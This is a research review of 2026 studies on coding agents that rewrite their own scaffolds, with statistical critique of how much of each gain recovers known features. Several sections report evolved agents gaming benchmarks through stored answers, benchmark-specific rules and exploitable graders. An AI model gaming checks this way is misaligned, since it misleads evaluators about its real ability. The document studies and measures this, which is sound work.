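Each gain is only 1.0 to 1.7 standard errors, but the average gain of 3.7 points is about 2.5, so the improvement is probably real. Xia and colleagues also took the mini-SWE-agent scores from existing results, which weakens the comparison. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists later leaderboard scores of 56.2% for GPT-5 mini and 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in the same scaffold. A change of version or settings can evidently move the score by as much as the new tools did.

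If mini-SWE-agent is the reference, the recovered share of these gains is zero, because it is also the starting agent. But the formula compares only scores, so it does not count the recovery of known features that the reference agent also lacks, such as an editor and a search tool, which were standard by 2024. SWE-agent is a better reference here because it has hand-designed tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved 43.6% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8%. The difference is less than one standard error, so the tools the model wrote for itself did about as well as those people had designed.

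The prompts can also hurt performance. On a sample of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 62% to 76% on the same tasks. It reached only 64% with the opening instructions alone, so the repeated reminder seems to matter, although a 12-point difference on 50 tasks could be due to chance. The 14-point gain looks larger than the 4.8-point gain on all 500 tasks because the unchanged agent did worse on this sample than on the full benchmark.

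### A missing number for the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Xia and colleagues also compare Live-SWE-agent with three earlier self-modifying systems on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 65.0%, while the best of the three, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, solved 56.7%. That lead is five tasks, or about 0.9 standard errors, so it would be weak evidence even if both agents used the same model. Live-SWE-agent more clearly saves computing time, because it needs no search beforehand.

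The results on all 500 tasks are more useful because they can be compared with a hand-built agent's score, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine's own comparison lacked. With GPT-5 mini, the shell-only agent rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The hand-built mini-SWE-agent scored 59.8% with the same model, which makes the recovered share of that rise 0.80. If its later leaderboard score of 56.2% is used instead, the share is 0.37. The evolved agent leads by 1.6 points in the first case and 5.2 in the second, both less than two standard errors. Live-SWE-agent scored 63.0% with the same model, so a search with 8,000 task attempts had no clear advantage over prompting the agent to create tools.

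### A bare agent that beat two hand-built scaffolds

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also started with an agent that had a single shell tool. They left out stored lessons, helper agents and middleware (code that runs between the model's calls). They reasoned that if people had already fitted the starting agent to the benchmark, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the search or from that agent.

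The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as building a program from source or recovering a damaged database. The starting agent and the evolved agent both ran on GPT-5.4.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| OpenCode, hand-built | 47.2% |
| Terminus-2, hand-built | 62.9% |
| Starting agent | 69.7% |
| Codex, hand-built | 71.9% |
| Evolved agent | 77.0% |

The starting agent had almost no features, but it beat two hand-built scaffolds and came within about two points of the third. If Codex ran on the same model, the recovered share is 2.2/7.3, or 0.30. With OpenCode as the reference, the share would be −3.1, which only means that the starting agent already scored higher than OpenCode. The 7.3-point gain is roughly 1.5 standard errors, without correcting for the choice of the best of ten rounds on the same tasks.

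A low recovered share does not show that the new features were invented, because they could have come directly from hand-built designs. In the first round, a separate agent read public material about coding agents and turned some of it into instructions for the starting agent.

Lin and colleagues then ran both agents on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4. The added features cut token use by 12% but raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks in 500.

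### Evolution against repeated attempts

A search spends many attempts on the benchmark before it returns its best agent. The same attempts could go directly into solving the tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this alternative. (They are a different group from the developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.) They took the starting agent from *Agentic Harness Engineering* and ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave every method five attempts per task:

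- Parallel attempts: the agent tries the task five times independently, and one result goes forward.
- Successive revision: each attempt builds on a summary of the one before.
- Shared evolution: after each round, a second agent reads the logs from all tasks and revises the scaffold for all of them.
- Evolution for one task: the second agent revises the scaffold after each attempt, for that task only.

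In one version of the experiment, the methods got no test feedback, and the model itself chose the result from parallel attempts. In the other, the methods could use the grading tests as feedback and to recognize a correct solution. The scores are averages over the three models, with two runs each.

| Method | No test feedback | With test feedback, solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
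| Starting agent, one attempt | 68.2% | |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Successive revision | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Evolution for one task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without feedback, shared evolution did no better than leaving the agent alone, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Parallel attempts raised the average by 4.1 points, which is about 1.5 standard errors.

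With feedback, a single run of the evolved agent solved 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the starting agent in that experiment. The gain of 2.1 points is less than one standard error. The 69.7% is not fairly comparable with the 82.0% from parallel attempts, because the grading tests picked the winner among those attempts. When both methods count any success in five, the gap shrinks to three points. People can use an evolved agent on new tasks without access to the tests, which is an advantage over parallel attempts. However, on 34 tasks that the search had not used, the average stayed at 63.2%.

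The result does not refute the 7.3-point gain reported in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds instead of ten, attempted each task once per round and turned off the agent that gathers public designs. When they doubled the budget with Claude Opus 4.6, a single run of the evolved agent scored 73.6%, barely more than the 73.0% after five rounds.

### Known features that no longer add points

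The second agent made sensible changes. It usually began by adding rules to the prompt, such as to produce a result early and to copy fragile files before modifying them. If those rules stopped helping, it added code that shortened long outputs, warned of an approaching step limit, or blocked submission when a required file was missing. SWE-agent had shortened old outputs in 2024, and the other changes are ordinary safeguards.

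So a run can restore known features without recovering many points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The remaining failures may come from the model's reasoning, which a better editor or a warning cannot fix. They also note that most revisions made for single tasks stored facts that a competent agent could find again within one attempt.

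Their parallel attempts also provide a control that the Darwin Gödel Machine study lacked, since it never gave its starting agent extra attempts. Here, making five attempts and choosing among them raised the unchanged starting agent's score by four points. That is within the range of Augment's estimate and supports the view that extra attempts explain only a small part of a 30-point gain.

### Games where evolution helped

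Wang and colleagues found larger gains in long games with unfamiliar rules. This time they started from well-engineered scaffolds, so that the agent would not be "merely recovering" standard designs. The scaffold changed during each game, and the changes lasted only for that game, as in Live-SWE-agent.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human on a level gets a quarter of the credit. The starting scaffold was VISTA, a hand-built system for these games, with its memory removed.

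| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA without memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Complete VISTA | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA that can also add tools and other features | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the most flexible version beat the starting scaffold in 19 of the 25 games, tied in two and did worse in four. But even here, part of the gain is recovery of performance lost when the researchers removed the memory from VISTA, a published design. Measured against complete VISTA, recovery accounts for 16.0 of the 34.2 points gained with Claude Opus 4.8 (47%) and 4.8 of the 17.1 points gained with GPT-5.6 Terra (28%). The remaining gains, about 18 and 12 points, came after people had given the agent commands for writing tools, instructions and automatic rules.

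The new tools did things that the starting scaffold could not. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread small symbols on the screen. When it could write only to a memory, it tried combinations for 1,415 actions and cleared one level of six. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that matched them after rotation or reflection, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 had to discover the rules of a sliding puzzle before it could write a program to solve it with breadth-first search, a textbook method. It needed 104 actions, compared with 271 with memory alone and 388 for the human baseline.

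EdgeBench is a cleaner test because the agents started with the full Claude Code and Codex scaffolds. In five tasks, the agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game. With Claude Opus 4.8, adapting the scaffold led to an average score of 54.7, compared with 48.3 when the agent spent the 12 hours revising the program in a fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.4, the averages were 49.8 and 45.9. Adapting the scaffold did better in seven of the ten combinations of task and model. This is modest evidence that the method can improve strong scaffolds when the task is unfamiliar and the agent gets detailed feedback.

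### Rules instead of tools

Yang and colleagues, who ran one procedure in eight languages with three models, used an even barer start. Its system prompt had two sentences, and the task prompt contained little more than the issue and the steps for submitting a patch. Each run had three rounds on 20 tasks, and the researchers then tested the result on tasks that the run had not used. The table shows the two models with substantial gains:

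| Language | Haiku 4.5: start | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: start | mini-SWE-agent | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9% | 61.9% | 87.1% | 34.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Java | 2.9% | 51.4% | 82.9% | 24.3% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| C | 30.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| JavaScript | 31.5% | 68.5% | 75.9% | 38.9% | 46.3% | 59.3% |
| TypeScript | 34.6% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 44.2% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
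| Rust | 11.1% | 31.5% | 72.2% | 18.5% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| Go | 13.0% | 25.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Python | 75.0% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 66.1% |

Averaged over the eight languages, the recovered share is about 0.6 with Haiku and 0.8 with DeepSeek. With GPT-5 mini, the average rose only from 33.5% to 34.8%, while mini-SWE-agent reached 36.1%. (The study describes 50 test tasks per language with three attempts each, but scores such as 12.9% and 87.1% fit 70 attempts and not 150. The results for single languages are therefore less precise than the description implies.)

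Much the same rules came back in different languages:

- Leave the test files alone.
- Keep the change small.
- Start from the failing test rather than from the text of the issue.
- Check that the code compiles.
- Run the failing test before submitting.

The specific commands depended on the language. The compilation check, for example, used `make -j4` in C++ and `go build` in Go. When the Haiku scaffolds for two languages were compared, an average of 55% of the general ideas found in either scaffold appeared in both, but only 12% of the specific commands and file names did. The procedure almost never produced a new tool.

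The first rule explains most of the gain. In the first round with C++ and Haiku, 16 of 18 failures occurred because the agent had fixed the source code but also added its own tests to existing test files. Those additions conflicted with the grader's test patch, so no test ran and the task counted as a failure even when the fix was correct. After a round that added the rule, the score on the 20 search tasks rose from 10% to 62.5%. Across the whole study, the evolved agents did better than the starting agents on 256 test tasks, and in 81% of these the starting agent had submitted a patch that changed test files.

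This is a very simple kind of recovery. Anthropic's 2024 prompt already told the model that the test files needed no changes, and Xia and colleagues' prompt, which is based on mini-SWE-agent's, also forbids editing them. The evolved scaffolds also gave the reason and named typical paths, which may help explain why Haiku often did better with them than with mini-SWE-agent. The rule matters this much only because of how the benchmark grades patches. In ordinary development, adding a test with a fix is usually good practice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gains partly reflects what the agent learned about the grading.

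### A planted obstacle that the search did not solve

Yang and colleagues also tested whether their procedure could discover something beyond general good practice. They planted an obstacle in the environment that made the usual test command fail with an error message naming the remedy. A useful scaffold would have recorded it for later tasks. The procedure instead wrote more general advice about checking one's work, and scores fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in one condition and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another. The researchers conclude that the procedure can recall known practices, but they have no evidence that it discovers new facts about an environment.

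Another experiment indicates that the original repairs were easy to find. Three different models wrote changes for the agent running on DeepSeek, which was tested on Go tasks. The score rose from 18.5% to 34.2% with changes from a small open model of 20 billion parameters, to 33.3% with those from DeepSeek itself, and to 35.6% with those from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the gain had depended on inventive design, the strongest model would probably have had a clearer lead.

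### Late safeguards

Once an agent can edit and test code reliably, it can still lose a correct solution at the end of a task. Wei and colleagues alternated between changing the scaffold of mini-SWE-agent and training its model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In a version where Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes, the second round of scaffold search ended with four additions:

| Addition | Problem it addresses |
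|---|---|
| Warning shortly before the step or time limit | The agent runs out of budget and submits nothing |
| One-time check for an empty patch | The agent has created a new file that the patch leaves out |
| Reminder to compare names with existing tests and code | The fix uses a function name or format that the project does not expect |
| Replacement of a patch that cannot be applied | The edits are sound but the submitted text is malformed |

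The check for empty patches resembles the first change the Darwin Gödel Machine made on SWE-bench, except that the agent continues the same attempt instead of starting again. When Qwen proposed its own changes, one of the resulting scaffolds had a similar check. In one task, the model fixed the code but submitted a written summary instead of the patch. The original scaffold accepted the summary, and the task failed. The new scaffold reported that the submission changed no files, and the model submitted a patch that solved the task.

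These safeguards can add several points. The scaffold that Qwen developed for itself raised the untrained model from 61.0% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate baseline without training, changes proposed by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the same model to 69.1%. An agent with only a shell can thus gain about eight points from a better scaffold, at least when a stronger model designs it. All four additions in the table are existing techniques.

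### Few features and a low score

A "weak" starting agent can mean one with few tools and instructions or one that solves few tasks, and an agent can be weak in the first sense without being weak in the second. With the same two-sentence prompt and the same shell, Haiku solved 2.9% of the tasks in Java and 75.0% in Python. In Java, it seldom got a valid patch through the grader.

A better measure of the starting agent's weakness is the score gap between it and a hand-built agent with the same model and tasks. This gap is the numerator of the recovered share and a rough estimate of how many points known features could restore.

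| Starting agent | Model and tasks | Start | Hand-built agent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine's | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | OpenHands, 51.0% | 31.0 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine's, without the editor | GPT-5 mini, SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | mini-SWE-agent, 59.8% | 6.6 |
| *Agentic Harness Engineering*'s | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | Codex, 71.9% | 2.2 |
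| Yang and colleagues' | Haiku 4.5, Java | 2.9% | mini-SWE-agent, 51.4% | 48.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' | Haiku 4.5, Python | 75.0% | mini-SWE-agent, 72.6% | −2.4 |

Before the search begins, experimenters can measure the gap between the starting agent and a hand-built one by running both on the benchmark. The search will probably begin with familiar repairs if the gap is large. A small gap makes later gains more interesting but harder to detect, especially on a benchmark with as few tasks as Terminal-Bench 2.

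## Do weaker starting agents gain more?

An agent can start with a low score because its scaffold lacks features, because its model is weak, or because the tasks are hard. Recovery concerns only the scaffold. Several 2026 studies report that the agents with the lowest starting scores gained the most, but these studies kept the starting scaffold fixed and compared different models or tasks. The closest thing to a test that varies only the starting scaffold is an older study by Hu and colleagues, who reran their search with an empty archive instead of human designs. The search that started empty scored higher in mathematics and lower in reading comprehension at the end.

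### One scaffold, twelve projects

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with an agent that had only a shell and a short prompt. (They are a different group from the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine.) The search used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and changes were not allowed to name a particular task, test or function. With GPT-5.4, the score on the other 450 tasks rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, a gain of about 2.7 standard errors.

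The researchers report that the largest gains came in projects where the starting scaffold was weakest. The table lists the projects they single out. The row for the other eight projects is calculated from the overall scores and the number of tasks per project.

| Project | Tasks | Start | Finish | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | 44 | 35.2% | 58.0% | 22.8 | 35% |
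| Eight other projects together | 174 | About 42% | About 46% | About 4 | About 7% |
| pytest | 19 | 52.6% | 68.4% | 15.8 | 33% |
| Django | 231 | 59.3% | 70.1% | 10.8 | 27% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 73.4% | Almost unchanged | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Every row used the same scaffold and model, so only the tasks differ. Sphinx, pytest, Django and scikit-learn fit the claim, but the other eight projects, taken together, started well below pytest and Django and gained much less. Low scores evidently had different causes in different projects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that Sphinx, pytest and Django tasks require repeated editing and testing, which the new tools made easier. The samples are small, though, and the gain on pytest was three tasks.

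Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher with the finished scaffold, at 73.8% compared with 70.0% for the bare agent. The paper names five projects that improved, and neither Sphinx nor pytest is among them. Either only GPT-5.4 needed the new tools on those two projects, or luck exaggerated their earlier gains.

The first 60 tasks for each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine all came from Django and Sphinx. If a better scaffold helps as much on these projects with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as it did with GPT-5.4, the choice of tasks made a large gain more likely.

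### One scaffold, different models

*HarnessX* (Darwin Agent Team, 2026) compares three models from the same starting scaffold, which people had assembled from published prompts and tool definitions. On SWE-bench Verified, each model had two attempts at each of 55 tasks, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. The final scores are each model's results in its best round, on the same tasks that the search used.

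| Model | Start | Best round | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13 tasks (23.6%) | 23 tasks (41.8%) | 18.2 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 tasks (45.5%) | 35 tasks (63.6%) | 18.2 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 tasks (76.4%) | 48 tasks (87.3%) | 10.9 | 46% |

The weakest model and GPT-5.4 both gained ten tasks, although GPT-5.4 started much higher. Measured by the share of failures removed, the order reverses and the strongest model improved the most. Using the best round also overstates the gain. Two rounds after its peak, GPT-5.4 had fallen to 28 tasks (50.9%), only three more than at the start.

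According to the paper, the weakest model consistently gained the most across benchmarks. Its results support this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and GAIA, a test of multi-step research, but not on WebShop, an online shopping test. There, Qwen3.5-9B started lowest and gained least, 13 points against 16 and 18 for the others. Small models also do not always start low. On a customer-service benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B started highest, at 93.5%, and gained 1.1 points.

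*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern across a wider range of models. It tested six models on SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold could change only by adding skills, written procedures that the agent loads when it needs them. Each model's gain is the best of three results, each with a different model writing the skills, so it is probably somewhat too high.

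| Model | Starting score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

The two models that started between 20% and 30% gained far more than those at either end. Strong models had fewer failures left to fix, while the weakest model had many but often failed to use what the scaffold offered. On SkillsBench, a benchmark built around procedures called skills, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one run it found the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, so the environment did not recognize the request. When it did load a skill, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

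Which starting agent gains the most also depends on the benchmark. On SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, rising 15.1 points from 5.8%.

By contrast, it mattered little which model wrote the skills. Averaged over three of the task-solving models, scores with the best and worst writers' skills differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. For one task, Lin, Wu and colleagues compared a skill written by the small Qwen3.5-9B with one written by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both had the same sequence of steps. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a 20-billion-parameter model's repairs were almost as good as those of a much stronger model.

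Qwen3-235B started at 20.7%, and the first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine started at 20.0%. But the second score understates the ability of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could already solve about half of the benchmark in a hand-built scaffold.

### A better first draft in mathematics

In *HarnessTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point in another way. Their system searches for solutions to open problems, such as packing circles into a square. One model writes scaffolds, and a second model uses them to improve a program that constructs a solution. Training changes only the first model's weights.

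They started from three different programs on one problem, which concerns how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Higher scores are better, and the best score in their comparison is 0.9636. The last column shows each gain as a fraction of the gap between the starting score and 0.9636.

| Starting program | Start | Finish | Gain | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
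| Default | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.026 | 38% |
| Stronger published program | 0.909 | 0.930 | 0.021 | 38% |
| Program produced by an earlier system, ThetaEvolve | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 31% |

The weaker starting agent gained slightly more than the stronger published one, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.013 to 0.007 over 15 rounds. It did not catch up, so the starting agent still affected the final score. Relative to the room each had to improve, the two gains were about equal.

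The comparison with coding agents is limited because the starting draft of the answer varies here, which is like giving a coding agent different half-finished patches. The scaffold corresponds to the agent's tools and instructions for improving the patch. The search also keeps its best program, so its score cannot fall between rounds, whereas a coding agent's score can fall when it changes its own tools. Each row is also a single run. The result makes it plausible that a bare agent would gain more than one with a better start but still finish behind it, though a study of agents would have to test this directly.

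### How luck and ceilings favour low starters

Agents with low starting scores can appear to gain more even when a run helps every agent equally. One reason is regression to the mean. An unusually low score is partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose two agents each have a true solve rate of 30%. On a sample of 60 tasks, each is expected to solve 18, with a standard error of about 3.5. By chance, the first solves 14 and the second solves 22. A self-modification run then raises both true rates to 40%, and each agent solves 24 tasks on a new test of 60. The first appears to have gained 16.7 percentage points and the second 3.3, although both gained 10.

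The size of this effect depends on how much the agents truly differ. Let *V* be the variance of their true starting scores and *E* the variance of the sampling error. If the real gain is unrelated to the starting score, a line fitted to measured gains against measured starting scores has an expected slope of −*E*/(*V* + *E*). If true scores are near 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points between agents, the slope is about −0.30 for 60 tasks and −0.05 for 500. On 60 tasks, an agent that measures ten points lower at the start will seem to gain three extra points on average by chance. Experimenters can avoid this by using one run of the starting agents to rank them and a second run to measure the gains.

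A ceiling on the score has a similar effect. Suppose flawed tests make 10% of tasks impossible, and a new scaffold fixes a quarter of the fixable failures. An agent that starts at 20% has 70 points of fixable failures and gains 17.5 points, while one that starts at 70% has 20 and gains 5. The table combines this effect with five points of bad luck for the lower starter and five points of good luck for the higher one.

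| | Lower starter | Higher starter |
|---|---|---|
| True starting score | 20% | 70% |
| Measured starting score | 15% | 75% |
| True final score | 37.5% | 75% |
| True gain (points) | 17.5 | 5 |
| Gain from the measured start (points) | 22.5 | 0 |

The improvement solved the same share of fixable failures for both agents, yet the reported gain would be large for one and zero for the other. Dividing a gain by the remaining failures corrects for the ceiling but can overcorrect. The last failures are often the hardest, so fixing a quarter of them may take more skill than fixing a quarter of the first ones.

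Choosing the best-scoring version from a run also inflates the final score. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They ran two methods for improving an agent's prompts or skills eight times each, then retested every intermediate version with eight attempts per task. The scores recorded during the searches rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, almost entirely because the searches kept versions that had scored well by luck. In the retests, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

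This error is too small to explain a 30-point rise on 200 tasks, but it could easily explain many of the shell-only agents' single-digit gains. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3.4-point difference between two methods on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 independent runs of each.

### Evo-Bench and its hand-built reference

The most direct comparison of a bare start with human designs comes from outside coding. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve a scaffold for three kinds of tasks: hard questions that mostly require web research (Search), professional work with documents and spreadsheets (Office), and mixed everyday tasks (General). The starting agent, called CodeAct, had only a shell and a command for submitting an answer. Each model had up to 20 rounds on 160 practice tasks, and the researchers then tested its final scaffold on 448 others.

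Huang and colleagues also tested a hand-built reference made of three scaffolds: MiroFlow for Search, Stirrup for Office and the benchmark's own scaffold for General. Calculating the recovered share requires the same task-solving model throughout, and the models almost certainly match. Huang and colleagues state that every experiment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash unless they say otherwise, and they name no other model for the reference. They had also run the same three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash when they chose practice tasks for building the benchmark.

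The table shows the scaffolds from the two most successful models, with the recovered share after each score.

| Area | Start | Hand-built | By GPT-5.6 Sol | Share | By Claude Opus 4.8 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 1.07 | 46.5 | 1.01 |
| Office | 38.4 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 1.72 | 39.7 | 4.23 |
| General | 48.4 | 56.3 | 59.4 | 0.72 | 56.3 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 1.07 | 45.8 | 1.11 |

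The gains in Search are very large, and they bring the agent almost exactly to the level of the hand-built scaffold. Web research is difficult without a search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol added one, along with a tool for fetching pages and another for removing clutter from them. This closely resembles how the coding agents regained a string-replacement edit.

The share is so high in Office because the gains were tiny, so the formula divides by only 3.2 or 1.3 points. The numbers mean only that neither scaffold reached the human design. In General, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold finished ahead of the human design, which Huang and colleagues call a milestone, but the lead is 38 to 36 in an area with 64 tasks.

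These areas also help separate the effect of a low starting score from that of a missing feature. Office started ten points below General but gained less, averaging 1.2 points over all nine models against 4.6 in General. The gains follow the same order as the gap between the starting agent and the hand-built one, which was 35.0 points in Search, 7.9 in General and 5.5 in Office. Three areas are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the idea that an agent gains most where its scaffold lacks something that people already know how to build.

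Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker and a stronger task-solving model. Overall, the weakest model gained the most, at 14 to 15 points, and the strongest gained the least, at 5 to 10. In Search, however, the weakest model gained only 10 to 14 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 25 to 34. This again suggests that a model must be good enough to use a new tool.

Task selection probably enlarged all the gains. Huang and colleagues had four models evolve scaffolds from the same bare start, then ran 12 of those scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks. They favoured tasks on which the scaffolds that were better overall also did better, so the scaffold matters on a larger share of the benchmark's tasks than it would in ordinary work. The benchmark may also favour evolved scaffolds over hand-built ones, because the researchers used evolved scaffolds to select the tasks. They ran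 each experiment only once.

### Dividing a gain into three parts

Even a gain that survives repeated testing can come from several sources. *Harness-Delta Attribution* separates them by testing four versions of an agent:

1. The starting agent.
2. The starting agent with as much computation per task as the evolved agent uses, for example through repeated attempts.
3. The evolved agent with detected shortcuts removed.
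4. The complete evolved agent.

Shortcuts are features that exploit a pattern in the benchmark, such as a stored answer or a rule that fits only its tasks. An analysis agent looks for them and sets up the comparisons, and a person checks both the matching of computation and the removal of shortcuts. If *S*₁ to *S*₄ are the scores of the four versions, then:

- overfitting = *S*₄ − *S*₃
- extra computation = *S*₂ − *S*₁
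- remainder = *S*₃ − *S*₂

The parts add up to the total gain, *S*₄ − *S*₁. The analysis may miss some shortcuts, so the first part is a minimum and the remainder is an upper limit on general improvement.

The study applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used in the search. On average, overfitting explained 54% of these gains and extra computation 14%, which leaves at most 32% for general improvement.

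ALFWorld is an extreme example of weaker starting agents gaining more. With one search method, all five models reached 100% on the tasks used in the search, so the lower a model started, the more it gained. The two smallest models rose from 0% to 100%, but their final scaffolds never called them, because a stronger model had written ordinary programs that solved the household tasks with fixed rules. Those programs also did well on new ALFWorld tasks, which follow the same rules, so a test on unseen tasks would not have revealed that the small models were unused.

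A low starting score can also come from how answers are graded. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 model-benchmark pairs with reported gains above three points. Adding one sentence to the starting prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain, often because the grader accepted only one answer format. After they fixed the graders that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A similar case is the rule about test files that Yang and colleagues' agents learned.

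The division looks quite different on SWE-bench Verified, where the remainder averaged about 90% in the five combinations with a significant gain. The improvement may still not have been general, because two of the five evolved agents did worse than their starting agents on 50 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did not gain at all.

One scaffold for the small model Qwen3-4B gained 27.1 points on 48 tasks, and its gain had all three parts. A warning against patches that add 12 or more lines accounted for 23% of the gain, because most of the benchmark's fixes are small. Extra model calls accounted for another 23%. The remaining 54% came from features such as a message that tells the model when an edit command has changed nothing.

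The new message is useful beyond one benchmark and needs little computation, so *Harness-Delta Attribution* correctly counts it in the remainder. But the idea isn't new, since SWE-agent already showed the model the result of each edit in 2024. A restored string-replacement edit would also count in the remainder, because it is neither a shortcut nor a way to make more attempts. Known methods that do use more attempts, such as choosing among several patches, would count partly as extra computation. The remainder therefore includes most of the gain from recovering known methods, along with any gain from discovering new ones.

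Separating the two requires a fifth version: the starting agent with the features that hand-built agents already had, at the same computation per task as the evolved agent. If its score is *S*₅, then *S*₅ − *S*₂ measures recovery and *S*₃ − *S*₅ measures what is left. Here is an invented example for a rise from 20% to 50%:

| Version | Score | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | |
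| With equal computation | 24% | Extra computation: 4 points |
| With known features as well | 42% | Recovery: 18 points |
| Evolved agent without shortcuts | 46% | Left over: 4 points |
| Complete evolved agent | 50% | Overfitting: 4 points |

This would improve on the recovered share, which compares agents that may differ in both computation and overfitting. It would still compare only scores, so to test whether the evolved agent's unfamiliar features contribute to its score, researchers would also need to remove them one at a time and see whether the score falls.
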